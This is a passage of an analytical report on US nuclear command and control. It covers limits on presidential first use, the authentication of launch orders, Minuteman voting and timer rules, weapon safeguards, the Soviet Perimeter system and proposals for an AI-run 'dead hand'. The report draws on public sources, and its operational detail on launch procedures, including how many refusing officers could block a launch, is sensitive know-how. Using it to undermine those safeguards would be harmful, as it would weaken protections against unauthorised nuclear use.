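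Neither Nixon nor Trump gave a nuclear order, so nobody had to choose between obeying the president and following the informal arrangement. Knight-Boyle points out that officers would have had no obligation to follow Schlesinger's or Milley's instructions. She quotes the national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who argue that depending on military disobedience "without clear legal backing" is unreliable and bad for the constitution.

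### Proposals to add a check

Legislators and scholars have proposed several ways to provide that backing. Most would restrict only the first use of nuclear weapons, leaving the president free to retaliate alone.

| Proposal | What it would require | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, from Senator Markey and Representative Ted Lieu | Approval by Congress before a nuclear first strike | Reintroduced in January 2025, not enacted |
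| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, from Representative Scott Peters | The secretary of defense certifies to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal | Introduced in May 2025, not enacted |
| Betts and Waxman's plan | The secretary of defense certifies that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except under enemy attack | Published in 2017, not adopted |
| Bill from Representative Elissa Slotkin | The secretary of defense notifies Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war | Introduced in September 2022, lapsed |

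The Congressional Research Service lists Slotkin's bill alongside those from 2025, but ProPublica's *H.R.8902* (2022) records no action on it after the House referred it to committees the day she introduced it. The bill expired with that Congress, and the 2025 bills will expire in January 2027. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Dumbacher finds that few members have signed on to bills restricting first strikes and thinks the bills are unlikely to advance.

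Congress has not limited the president's sole authority, but many Americans are uneasy about it. Knight-Boyle reports that in a poll published in 2023 by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with that authority. The figure does not show which alternative they would prefer.

Supporters of congressional approval argue that a nuclear first strike is plainly an act of war, so the decision already belongs to Congress. Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in 1984 that "presidential first use is unlawful" under existing law. Opponents answer that the president commands the armed forces, and that Congress cannot dictate which weapons a commander in chief uses once a war has begun. Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*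 (2017) says it is unresolved whether Congress can limit the power to launch. The constitutional case for the bill is stronger when the United States is at peace than when it is already at war. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that a president would most likely raise first use during a crisis with a nuclear-armed enemy or during a regional war, so the country could be in either situation when the question arises.

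Requiring a second official's consent raises other difficulties. At the hearing, Senator Tom Udall suggested the vice president, who is at least elected. McKeon doubted that diluting the president's authority this way was wise, and warned against changing the process for all presidents out of distrust of one. Knight-Boyle objects that a secretary of defense is unelected, owes the job to the president and might be dead or unreachable in a crisis. An unreachable secretary is a serious problem for retaliation but much less so for a first strike, when there is usually time to find a deputy. The secretary's dependence on the president is harder to fix, because a president can dismiss a secretary who refuses to consent.

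The argument about deterrence depends on the cases between retaliation and an unprovoked strike. McKeon gave the example of good intelligence that an enemy was about to fire missiles at the United States from their launch pads. He considered such an attack imminent, so the president could act without Congress. The weaker the evidence, the closer a pre-emptive strike comes to preventive war. Under any law that treats the two differently, somebody must decide which one applies, and Knight-Boyle worries that an argument about this could delay an urgent order or confuse the officers who receive it.

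Kehler doubted that Congress could foresee every scenario, and feared that new limits would weaken deterrence and the crews' trust in their commanders. Rubio argued that allies who doubted American protection might build their own nuclear weapons. He also defended keeping enemies unsure whether the United States would use nuclear weapons first, and suggested that this uncertainty may have discouraged Saddam Hussein from using chemical or biological weapons in 1991. On the other side, Senator Ben Cardin told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a nuclear war was now most likely to grow out of a conflict with a smaller power such as North Korea. In such a conflict, the president would not be about to lose the American arsenal and could take time to consult Congress.

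Requiring approval would somewhat weaken the threat of first use, because a vote is slow and public. It would have little effect on the threat of retaliation, which is what deters a nuclear attack on the United States. Feaver was wary of legislation but thought it worth examining extra steps to validate an order when there is plenty of time.

### The Iran war and the limits of Congress

Feaver also told the senators that presidents had in practice asked Congress for authorisation before starting a conflict, as George W. Bush did in 2002. This can no longer be assumed, because on 28 February 2026 Trump ordered an attack on Iran without Congress's approval, as *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran* (Mascaro, 2026) reported. Many Democrats called the attack illegal. In June, the House voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48 to order US troops out of the war. According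 to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026), the resolution did not have the force of law and the war went on.

The war revived fears of a nuclear first strike. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president showed psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that by November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. These appeals show alarm, but they are not evidence of a plan to use the weapons. Dumbacher quotes Trump telling the UN General Assembly that "we just can't ever use them".

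The June votes show how little Congress can do once a president has acted. At present, a president can order a first strike without approval from Congress. Markey and Lieu's bill would make such an order unlawful. Officers could then refuse it because Congress had not approved the strike, instead of having to rely on a contestable judgement about proportionality. A president might still claim that the law was unconstitutional, but an officer who refused could cite the statute.

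The bills that rely on certificates would do less, because they would require officials to confirm that an order is valid and legal, which largely repeats what the decision conference is meant to establish. Under the present procedures, the president's code verifies the president's identity, the codes in the launch message verify its origin, and lawyers consider whether the strike is lawful. Advisers can tell a president that a lawful strike would be a terrible mistake, but nobody has the authority to stop it for that reason.

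## How do crews verify and carry out a launch order?

Unless someone talks the president out of a strike, the order goes to the Pentagon's command center and then to the crews. The Department of Defense and the Air Force have published a good deal about the crews' part, including the locks on the weapons and how many people must act, but much less about the launch message sent to crews. The public depends for that information on researchers and former officers such as Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*).

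### The president's card

Before the command center acts on an order, the president has to prove his identity with a code on a plastic card, which officials call the biscuit. A machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new random code every day. Knight-Boyle writes that some presidents leave the card in the football and others carry it themselves. In Blair's timeline, which the disarmament group Global Zero (2020) published, the president tells the command center which option to carry out, an officer challenges him to identify himself, and he answers with the code. Blair allows half a minute for this.

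The "nuclear codes" that the president carries on a card only show that the person giving the order is the president. The military holds the codes that unlock the weapons and sends them to the crews as part of the order.

President Clinton reportedly mislaid his authentication card for months. Anyone who found it would still have had to reach the command center and convince its officers that they were talking to Clinton. The more serious risk was that Clinton might have been unable to prove his identity in an emergency. Public accounts do not explain what the officers would have done then.

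If the public accounts are right, command center staff can get everything they need to compose a message that crews would accept, even if the president has not given an order. Other safeguards make this difficult, but crews could not tell from checking the message that the order was missing.

### The Emergency Action Message

Officers at the command center turn the president's order into an Emergency Action Message (EAM). Knight-Boyle puts its length at about 150 characters, and Blair's timeline at half a tweet. According to both, it contains:

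- the strike plan to carry out
- the time to launch
- authentication codes, which show that the message is genuine
- unlock codes, which free the weapons for use

Sources differ on who receives the launch order. The Congressional Research Service writes that the order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and that STRATCOM then implements it. Blair wrote that the command center sends it directly to the crews who launch the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a path from the national command system straight to the submarines, aircraft and missiles, which supports Blair's account. If he was right, STRATCOM's commander can argue with the president during the decision conference but cannot delay the order afterwards by failing to pass it on.

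A crew that receives the message opens a locked safe and takes out a card from the Sealed Authenticator System. The officers compare the codes on the card with those in the message. If they match, the message came from somebody with access to the secret codes. An outsider could imitate the format of an order but would need the codes to pass this check.

A STRATCOM instruction of June 2020 sets out the full sequence, from transmitting the message through receiving, decoding, validating and authenticating it to unlocking and releasing the weapon. Hayes (2026) examines the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, after his research institute obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. STRATCOM requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary within the time limit. An officer who missed the deadline because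 he or she paused to question a valid order would presumably count as a failure by this measure.

STRATCOM uses the estimate to find weaknesses, but leaves it out of the weapon reliability figure that planners use to calculate damage expectancy. In Hayes's hypothetical example, a missile is 90% reliable and there is an 85% chance that its crew will receive the order and act on it, so the chance that the crew acts and the missile works is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. He fears that the omission could make a president too confident that a strike would go as planned, though this is conjecture.

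The communications system's peacetime performance offers some reassurance. General Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in March 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months, though he could not really explain why, because engineers had built the system 50 years earlier along many different pathways. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who argued that no single figure could usefully describe how well communications would work in a nuclear war, because satellites, aircraft and ground stations would drop out and perhaps reconnect as the attack went on.

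### Centralised control and centralised execution

The crews' role reflects the Joint Chiefs of Staff's requirement for both centralised control and centralised execution. National leaders directly decide where nuclear forces go and how they are used (centralised control), and the forces respond directly to national authority when they carry out those decisions (centralised execution).

The plan in the launch message fixes the targets, the message gives the launch time, and the missile crew's job is to follow both exactly. The crew doesn't have the discretion that a squadron commander may have in conventional war. A commander ordered to destroy a bridge may be able to choose the approach, wait for clouds to clear, or hold off because refugees are crossing.

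By this standard, the directive General Spaatz received in July 1945 was closer to a conventional order, because it let him choose among four cities and wait for good weather. Early bombing technology made some of that freedom unavoidable. Today's crews have less freedom partly because a large strike depends on timing, and a crew that improvised could disrupt the rest of the plan. Limiting their discretion also helps with both halves of the always/never problem, since a crew with discretion might fire when the president did not want it to, or fail to fire when he did.

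### Land-based missiles

The Air Force has 400 Minuteman III missiles at bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Minuteman III (LGM-30G)*. Crews of two officers work 24-hour shifts in underground launch control centers. Each center is normally responsible for ten missiles, but another center can take over if it fails, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance*. Five centers serve a squadron of 50 missiles.

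Public accounts give the following steps after a launch order arrives:

1. The two officers decode the message and check it against their sealed codes.
2. They enter the number of the strike plan into their launch computer, which gives the missiles their targets. In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean.
3. They use the unlock code from the message to enable the missiles. An Air Force code controller compared this to cocking a pistol in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.
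4. At the launch time, they turn a key and three other switches simultaneously. This sends a "launch vote" to the missiles.

The last step requires two people. In older control centers, the two keys were 12 feet apart, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The officers also checked each other by having the commander read the code aloud letter by letter and the deputy repeat it, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. Newer consoles are faster but still require two people.

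The missiles launch only if two separate crews vote to launch, which prevents a single control center from "going rogue", in the words of Air Force Global Strike Command. Each vote can cover any number of missiles in the squadron, including those another crew normally looks after.

The unlock codes have to match codes in the missile hardware. Air Force teams visit each silo every year to change the hardware codes, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they can do only about ten silos a day. Changing the president's card would not change these codes.

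Nobody has ordered a crew to launch an armed Minuteman III at an enemy, according to the Department of War (the Department of Defense's secondary name since 2025). Evidence about how crews would behave therefore comes from training and tests. Hayes notes that the Air Force runs a simulated launch twice a year, in which crews turn their keys but the launch sequence stops just before the missiles fire.

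### How many officers could block a launch?

Knight-Boyle writes that a launch would go ahead even if six of a squadron's ten officers refused. That could happen only if the six made up three whole two-person crews, leaving the other two crews to cast the two votes needed.

Four refusers are enough to block the launch if each belongs to a different crew, because each prevents a colleague from casting a vote, leaving only one complete crew. The launch can proceed if three or fewer crews contain at least one refuser, but not if four or five do.

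| Officers who refuse, out of ten | Can the launch proceed? | Chance of blocking it if refusers are spread at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Yes | 0% |
| 4 | Unless all are in different crews | 38% |
| 5 | Only if they are confined to three crews | 76% |
| 6 | Only if they make up three whole crews | 95% |
| 7 or more | No | 100% |

The percentages come from counting the possible groups of officers. There are 210 ways to choose four officers from ten. To put them in four different crews, there are five choices of which crew to leave out and two choices of officer in each of the others, which makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 80 ways. The chance that four officers chosen at random are all in different crews is therefore 80 in 210, or 38%. There are also 210 ways to choose six officers, but only ten of those groups make up three whole crews, so six refusers scattered at random would almost always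 block a launch.

Real refusals would probably cluster, because two officers who share a small room and receive the same message are likely to talk, and one might persuade the other to refuse or to comply. If officers who share a room tend to refuse together, a given number of refusers is less likely to block the launch.

The calculation also assumes that all five centers are working and connected, that an officer who refuses only declines to turn the key, and that nobody replaces that officer in time. It leaves out any way a crew could actively inhibit a launch, as well as any launch from the air.

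Two votes out of five is a compromise between the "always" and "never" requirements. If an enemy destroyed three of the five centers, or three crews refused the order, the remaining two crews could still launch the missiles. Four officers in two crews could cast enough votes for an unauthorised launch, but they would also need the unlock code, which they do not have until an order arrives.

### Launching from the air

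The airborne launch control system aboard the E-6B backs up the underground crews. The Congressional Research Service and the Pentagon both assign this job to the E-6B, though Air & Space Forces Magazine names the E-4B.

The Air Force tests the system about once a year. Air Force Global Strike Command reported one test in which an airborne crew launched an unarmed missile from Vandenberg in California. STRATCOM also checks the radio links to the silos in exercises called Giant Ball. Hayes reports that STRATCOM treats 99% connectivity as satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable.

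The aircraft weakens the underground officers' ability to block a launch. In the Air Force museum's account of the older Minuteman system, an airborne command center could provide the second authority in place of another underground crew. If that still applies, the aircraft and one complete underground crew would be enough to launch, and blocking it would require at least one officer in each of the five underground crews to refuse. If the airborne crew can launch without any underground vote, as its backup role implies, the underground officers could not block a launch just by not turning their keys. Public sources do not explain when the silos accept commands from the aircraft. The launch would not be automatic, since the people aboard would still have to act.

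### Submarines, bombers and fighters

On a submarine, the checks against an unauthorised launch are the number of people aboard who must take part and a code that the crew does not have in advance. Other submarines have no vote. The captain and executive officer open a safe to get the key that allows the missiles to fire. According to Knight-Boyle, a launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If this is right, any one of them could delay the launch, at least until the captain found a replacement. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrived.

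The Trident missile system now has a coded control device that requires a code from the command center. This closes the Cold War gap that made a rogue submarine crew more dangerous than a rogue missile crew, but the submarine cannot retaliate if the code never reaches it. The E-6B also relays orders to submarines, partly because of that danger.

Bomber crews also need a code from outside to complete the circuit that prepares their bombs or cruise missiles for arming. Bombers, unlike missiles, can be called back. Their crews can take off before the order to attack arrives, because flying the aircraft and releasing a nuclear weapon need separate authority.

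Some NATO allies have fighter aircraft that can carry US nuclear bombs. An American unit keeps custody of the bombs meant for these aircraft. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) allows the unit to hand them over only after it receives a valid nuclear control order, even in an emergency, so an allied government's decision to use a bomb is not enough to release it.

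### What the safeguards protect against

Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present for any operation with a nuclear weapon, not just for turning launch keys, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must understand the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step.

Permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks on a weapon or its delivery system that prevent arming or launching until somebody enters the right code. The Pentagon also uses coded controls in the launch systems for missiles and bombers, and people often call these PALs too. The safety manual describes warhead locks only as devices that "delay" deliberate unauthorised use. A thief with enough time and expertise might defeat a lock, so guards and other defences still matter.

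Personnel reliability screening covers people who handle nuclear weapons, control access to them, or handle sealed authenticators. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, it includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of personnel records and professional qualifications, and an interview. Supervisors reassess people on the job and can remove them from nuclear duties. Screening can identify someone whose judgement has become unreliable, but it does not assess whether a particular launch order is wise.

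The surety standards require that weapons not produce a nuclear explosion in an accident, that people not be able to deliberately arm or launch them without authority or set them off by mistake, and that the weapons be secure. Designers must keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash or fire. For a stockpile of 4,000 weapons, the first limit means a chance of no more than about one in 250,000 that any of them would explode accidentally in normal conditions during their lifetimes. These limits are engineering requirements, not measured accident rates.

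Modern warheads have two independent safety switches, called stronglinks, that keep electrical energy away from the parts needed for a nuclear explosion. One responds only to a unique signal of human intent, which the weapon cannot store and a person must enter as part of the arming process. This signal shows that someone meant to use the weapon, but not whether they had a good reason. The other switch responds when sensors detect the expected flight path. A lightning strike should not produce either signal.

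| Safeguard | Unauthorised use | Accident | Bad judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Yes, unless both people collude | Yes, by catching mistakes | Only about the task itself |
| PALs and other coded locks | Yes, if the codes remain secret | Partly, by preventing arming | No |
| Personnel reliability screening | Yes, by removing risky people | Yes, by removing unfit people | Partly, among those screened |
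| Surety standards | Yes | Yes | No |

Even in an emergency, when personnel may depart from many safety rules, the standards forbid using a nuclear weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order. Official texts differ slightly on who may authorize a launch. The Joint Chiefs' 2020 version of the standards forbids deliberate launch "except when directed by the President", while the safety manual allows it when carrying out emergency war orders or at the direction of "competent authority". The manual's wording would leave room for predelegation, but it does not show that any exists.

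### The president's act and the crews' acts

Launching land-based missiles from underground launch centers takes at least four officers in two places, who must check the message, enable the missiles and turn their keys. If all the crews do nothing, the missiles stay in their silos, so carrying out the order requires human action. But no particular crew is essential, because other crews can supply the votes needed to launch. A submarine launch depends more on particular individuals, if the reported four-person procedure is accurate.

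The president has to choose a strike, state the choice and prove his identity. The personnel reliability programme does not cover him, and the two-person rule does not require a second person to approve his decision. The crews' checks are more demanding, but they concern where the order came from and how people carry it out. This fits Blair's description of the system's purpose, to "speedily enable, not block" a president's use of nuclear weapons.

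A single presidential decision may also cover more than one strike. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a president could approve an initial attack and contingency strikes together, and that crews might receive several unlock codes. Later orders would have to follow the president's guidance, but the president would not need to authenticate each one. The president would have approved the later strikes before knowing what the first had done, and crews would still have to carry out every launch.

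## Does any part of the system act unless a human stops it?

No public evidence suggests that the United States could use a nuclear weapon through human inaction alone. But some parts of the system do act unless a human stops them, and one of them can apparently launch a missile after a single crew has voted to do so.

Early warning is the clearest example of a part that acts unless a human stops it. Satellites transmit data on a launch, and ground stations relay it, without anyone's permission. If the Air Force lets AI choose the route for a president's message, as General Neuman would like, that will probably work the same way. Staff who watch these processes and can discount a bad reading are "on the loop". But neither process releases a weapon, and if everyone ignored the warning data, the US would not launch.

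### One vote and a timer

A Minuteman launch normally requires votes from two crews. Few public accounts explain what happens if only one crew votes, but the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), as amended in December 2024, set a minimum of 30 minutes for a "one-vote timer". The delay gives crews in other control centers time to "recognize and inhibit a single execute launch command".

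The rules do not specify what happens when the timer runs out. Presumably the single vote then takes effect and the missile launches, because otherwise the other crews would not need time to stop it. If so, those crews are on the loop once a colleague's vote has started the timer.

The feature dates back to at least 1996, when the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* set the same 30-minute minimum for most of the force and six hours for one version of the ground equipment.

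Its likely purpose is to let a squadron retaliate after an enemy has destroyed four of its five control centers. It would be of little use for launching under attack, because a lone vote cast after a warning of Russian missiles would take effect only once the first warheads had landed, and could then launch only the missiles that had survived.

Several other rules keep a lone crew from exploiting the timer:

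- At least two control centers must monitor each missile and be able to inhibit its launch.
- A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command to enable or launch a missile must start inhibiting it immediately.
- If one center could launch a missile that no other center could stop, someone must lock the missile's safety switch by hand.
- If only one center in a squadron can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, and nobody has locked them, its crew must normally erase its launch codes and keep only the code for inhibiting.

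The last rule has a wartime exception. At higher states of readiness, the remaining crew may keep its launch codes. The U.S. Air Force then wants a second crew in the same control center as soon as possible. Both crews must authenticate an order before either acts on it. Four people still take part, but nobody in another center can check them.

The timer also changes what it takes to refuse an order. Suppose one officer in each of four crews declines to turn the key. Without a second vote, there is no prompt launch, but the fifth crew's vote would apparently take effect when the timer ran out, unless another crew had inhibited the launch. Officers who want to stop an order may therefore have to inhibit the launch as well as refuse to turn their keys. Even that may fail, because several centers together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, according to an officer quoted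 by F.E. Warren Air Force Base. The officer also said that "One crew can't launch by themselves", which seems to be true only if another crew steps in before the timer expires.

Two officers with a valid unlock code still have to turn their keys to start the timer, so the Minuteman force is not automatic.

### When a crew stops answering

Another Minuteman timer takes effect if the crew doesn't respond. According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, the launch system prompts the crew for a response about every six hours. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept launch commands from an aircraft, on the assumption that the crew is dead. The Air Force's safety rules forbid crews to let a "hold-off timer" for the airborne launch center reach zero without authorisation. This timer is probably part of the same mechanism.

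By the strict definition the crew is on the loop here, since the change happens unless somebody prevents it. But the change only affects who can launch the missiles, and officers aboard the aircraft would still have to send valid codes. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian quoted by The War Zone, added that any other control center can answer the prompt, and that an airborne command post is not normally in the air to respond. The safety rules also require someone to lock a missile by hand if no center can block unauthorised access from the air.

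### Missile defence

The strongest argument for supervised automation in missile defence is speed. An operator may have several minutes to approve an interceptor against a single missile from Russia, but nobody could approve each shot separately if hundreds of warheads and decoys arrived together. Directive 3000.09 already lets crews set a ship's gun to fire automatically for this reason.

The two possible errors also differ greatly in the harm they can do. If an interceptor fires at a false target, the main loss is usually the interceptor, though another country could misread the launch. If it fails to fire at a real warhead, a city may be destroyed, so it makes sense to fire by default and let a person stop it. A mistaken nuclear launch, however, could start the war that the weapons exist to prevent, and if the launch is delayed, the submarines can still retaliate.

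Missile defence falls outside the promises about nuclear use only because today's interceptors are not nuclear, unlike the air-defence weapons covered by Eisenhower's first advance permission. If the United States went back to nuclear interceptors, it would have to choose between keeping its promise of a human in the loop and gaining the speed of automatic fire.

### After launch

Nobody can recall a land- or sea-based missile after launch or disarm its warheads in flight. The missile's guidance computer steers it under power for about the first three minutes. The warheads then separate and fall towards their targets, where they arm and detonate without further instructions. A president who discovers a mistake during the remaining 20 minutes or so can warn the other side but cannot stop the warheads.

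Under the Pentagon's categories, a ballistic missile counts as semi-autonomous because the strike plan names its target. Analysts usually equate "semi-autonomous" with having a human "in the loop", but the label describes only the decision to fire. It doesn't indicate whether anyone could reverse that decision afterward.

A self-destruct signal would let a president correct a mistake, but an enemy who learned the signal could use it to defeat the whole strike. This is another case of the always/never problem, and here the United States has given priority to weapons always working when ordered.

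A president can send bombers into the air to protect them from an attack, or to show resolve, without deciding to use their weapons. During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command had its bombers fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue, so the crews did not need a recall message. It first called this procedure "fail-safe" and later "positive control".

Once bomber crews have an order to attack, they will carry it out unless they receive a recall. The president is on the loop at that stage, able to call them back. The crews are still in the loop because they have to release the weapons themselves. Their bombs and cruise missiles cannot be recalled after they leave the aircraft.

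### What "terminate" can mean

The 2022 posture review and the 2026 report to the NPT conference also commit the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to end nuclear use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list termination alongside execution among the decisions the command system must carry to the forces. A missile in flight cannot be stopped, so the commitment must refer to weapons not yet launched or released.

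A president who changed his mind immediately might stop part of a strike. By Blair's timeline, the last land-based missiles leave their silos about seven minutes after the crews receive the order. If a cancellation takes as long to send as the original order, the president has at most a few minutes to issue one that could still stop any launches, and the first missiles might already have launched.

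Termination makes more sense in a longer war. A president could turn bombers around, order submarine crews not to fire their remaining missiles, or withdraw approval for later strikes. This is probably what General Cotton meant when he said that nuclear officers must know when to stop. Stopping depends on communications that may be failing by then. If a president has approved follow-up attacks in advance and then loses contact with the forces, officers may carry out those attacks even though he wants to stop. Truman was in a similar position in August 1945, when the bombings would go ahead unless he intervened, but he was able to intervene.

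### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer to machine-triggered retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated the system, sensors monitored Soviet territory for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the system could not communicate with the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. Some form of Perimeter may still be in service.

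Accounts differ on how much that official mattered. A 1993 New York Times article quoted by The War Zone described a system that needed no decision from anyone in the bunker. Officers would switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detected an attack on Moscow and a break in communications, it would send signals to special rockets. In 2009, the journalist David Hoffman, who published a book on the subject that year, described three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the rockets. The rockets would then fly across the country, transmitting launch commands to the remaining missiles.

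Most writers now accept something like Hoffman's version, though few details are public. If it is right, the officers were in the loop, because nothing would have happened unless they acted. In the 1993 version, people were at most on the loop, and only if someone was still alive to switch the system off.

Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, resembles American predelegation more than the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. The Furtherance orders also passed the decision to officers if there had been an attack and nobody could find the president. Perimeter used sensors to check for the same two conditions. It is unclear whether Perimeter's three officers had a real choice or had orders as rigid as those that worried Clark Clifford in 1968.

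The United States also had rockets for this purpose. From 1963 to 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System could broadcast a launch message from the edge of space, but people had to decide to use it. The War Zone supposes that missiles in silos whose crews were dead would have received the message and launched automatically, but it cites no document to support this.

### An American "dead hand"

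In August 2019, two retired military officers who taught and researched nuclear strategy proposed going further. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the American command system was built for an age when missiles came from deep inside the Soviet Union and left time to respond. Their article, which also appeared on an Air Force site as Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, cited hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI as reasons the system might now be too slow for a president to make a considered decision and get an order out. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up their solution as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button.

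The premise is correct but incomplete. A missile from a nearby submarine could already arrive before the ordinary launch procedure is finished, and a machine could skip the briefing and deliberation. But it would rely on the same sensors, so it could not respond to a cruise missile that they failed to detect. It would also remove the pause in which officers have caught every false alarm so far.

Perimeter guarded against false alarms by waiting for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a radar track. An American system that also waited for explosions would be less likely to start a war by accident, but it would not need to be fast, so shrinking warning time would no longer be a reason to build it. The better argument for such a system is that an enemy might kill everyone with authority to retaliate. Succession, airborne command posts and submarines already address that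 danger, though none is certain to work.

The replies were mostly hostile. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, wrote that the idea "Should Remain a Dead Issue". Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use. They set out the main objections:

- Warning systems make mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on.
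- Engineers have almost no real data on nuclear war with which to train a machine.
- People may trust the machine too much to question it, or have no time to correct it.
- A hacker could set the system off, or disable it before an attack.

In a later article, Lowther and McGiffin argued that America needs a dead hand "more than ever" (linked in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). No US government has adopted the proposal, and the promises made since 2022 rule it out.

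### Would an automated threat work better?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter an attack, but it might also help an aggressor. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Strategists compare such a crisis to two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly make the threat believable and force the other side to back down.

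Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on.

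The experiment had three rounds. In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version. In February 2024, about 1,060 others each read one version with the sentences stating outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision removed. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions, in random order.

| Automated threat compared with Putin's own | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
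|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. But between 42% and 47% supported military action, depending on the version, so automating the threat was far from decisive.

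The MPs' answers do not fit the theory very well. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, but did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz guess that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome, or that they may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Reading the two versions side by side may also have made the MPs pay more attention to the difference between them. The later *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* says simply that automated threats were more credible, which was true of the public samples but not of the MPs.

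The experiment also avoided the hardest practical problem, because participants were told that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the system was on and that the government itself could not switch it off. If a leader can cancel the launch, the system is safer but less frightening, so an automated threat works best when no human can intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system, but they fear that others will be tempted to, and they point out that Russia has not promised to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons.

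### Which label fits which part

| Part of the system | What happens if the people concerned do nothing | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Launch detection and data relay | The data reach the command centers | On the loop, but no weapon is involved |
| President's decision | No strike | In the loop |
| Minuteman crews before any vote | The missiles stay in their silos | In the loop |
| Other Minuteman crews after a single vote | The missile apparently launches when the timer ends | On the loop |
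| Minuteman crews answering the regular prompt | The missiles begin to accept commands from an aircraft | On the loop for access, in the loop for launch |
| Missile defence on automatic | Interceptors fire | On the loop, without nuclear weapons |
| Missiles in flight | The warheads reach their targets | Out of the loop |
| Bombers awaiting an order to attack | They turn back | In the loop |
| President after ordering bombers to attack | The crews carry on | On the loop |
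| Perimeter, in Hoffman's account | No launch | In the loop |

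## How much control do people have when machines supply the information?

If the president does nothing, there is no strike, so the president is in the loop. Critics of the official promise accept this but think it proves little, because a president who has minutes to judge and sees only what machines have selected may be approving a conclusion he has no way to question.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes an extreme case in which machines do everything from processing the sensor data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation. The article argues that this would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop. It would satisfy only the narrower promises, which cover the decision alone. Whether or not the promise was kept, the leader would have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

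Presidents relied on computers to warn them of attacks long before anyone proposed using AI, and the computers were sometimes wrong. A person controls a decision based on a machine's output only if they could discover an error in the output before acting on it. Three false alarms show how people caught such errors in time.

### The training tape, 1979

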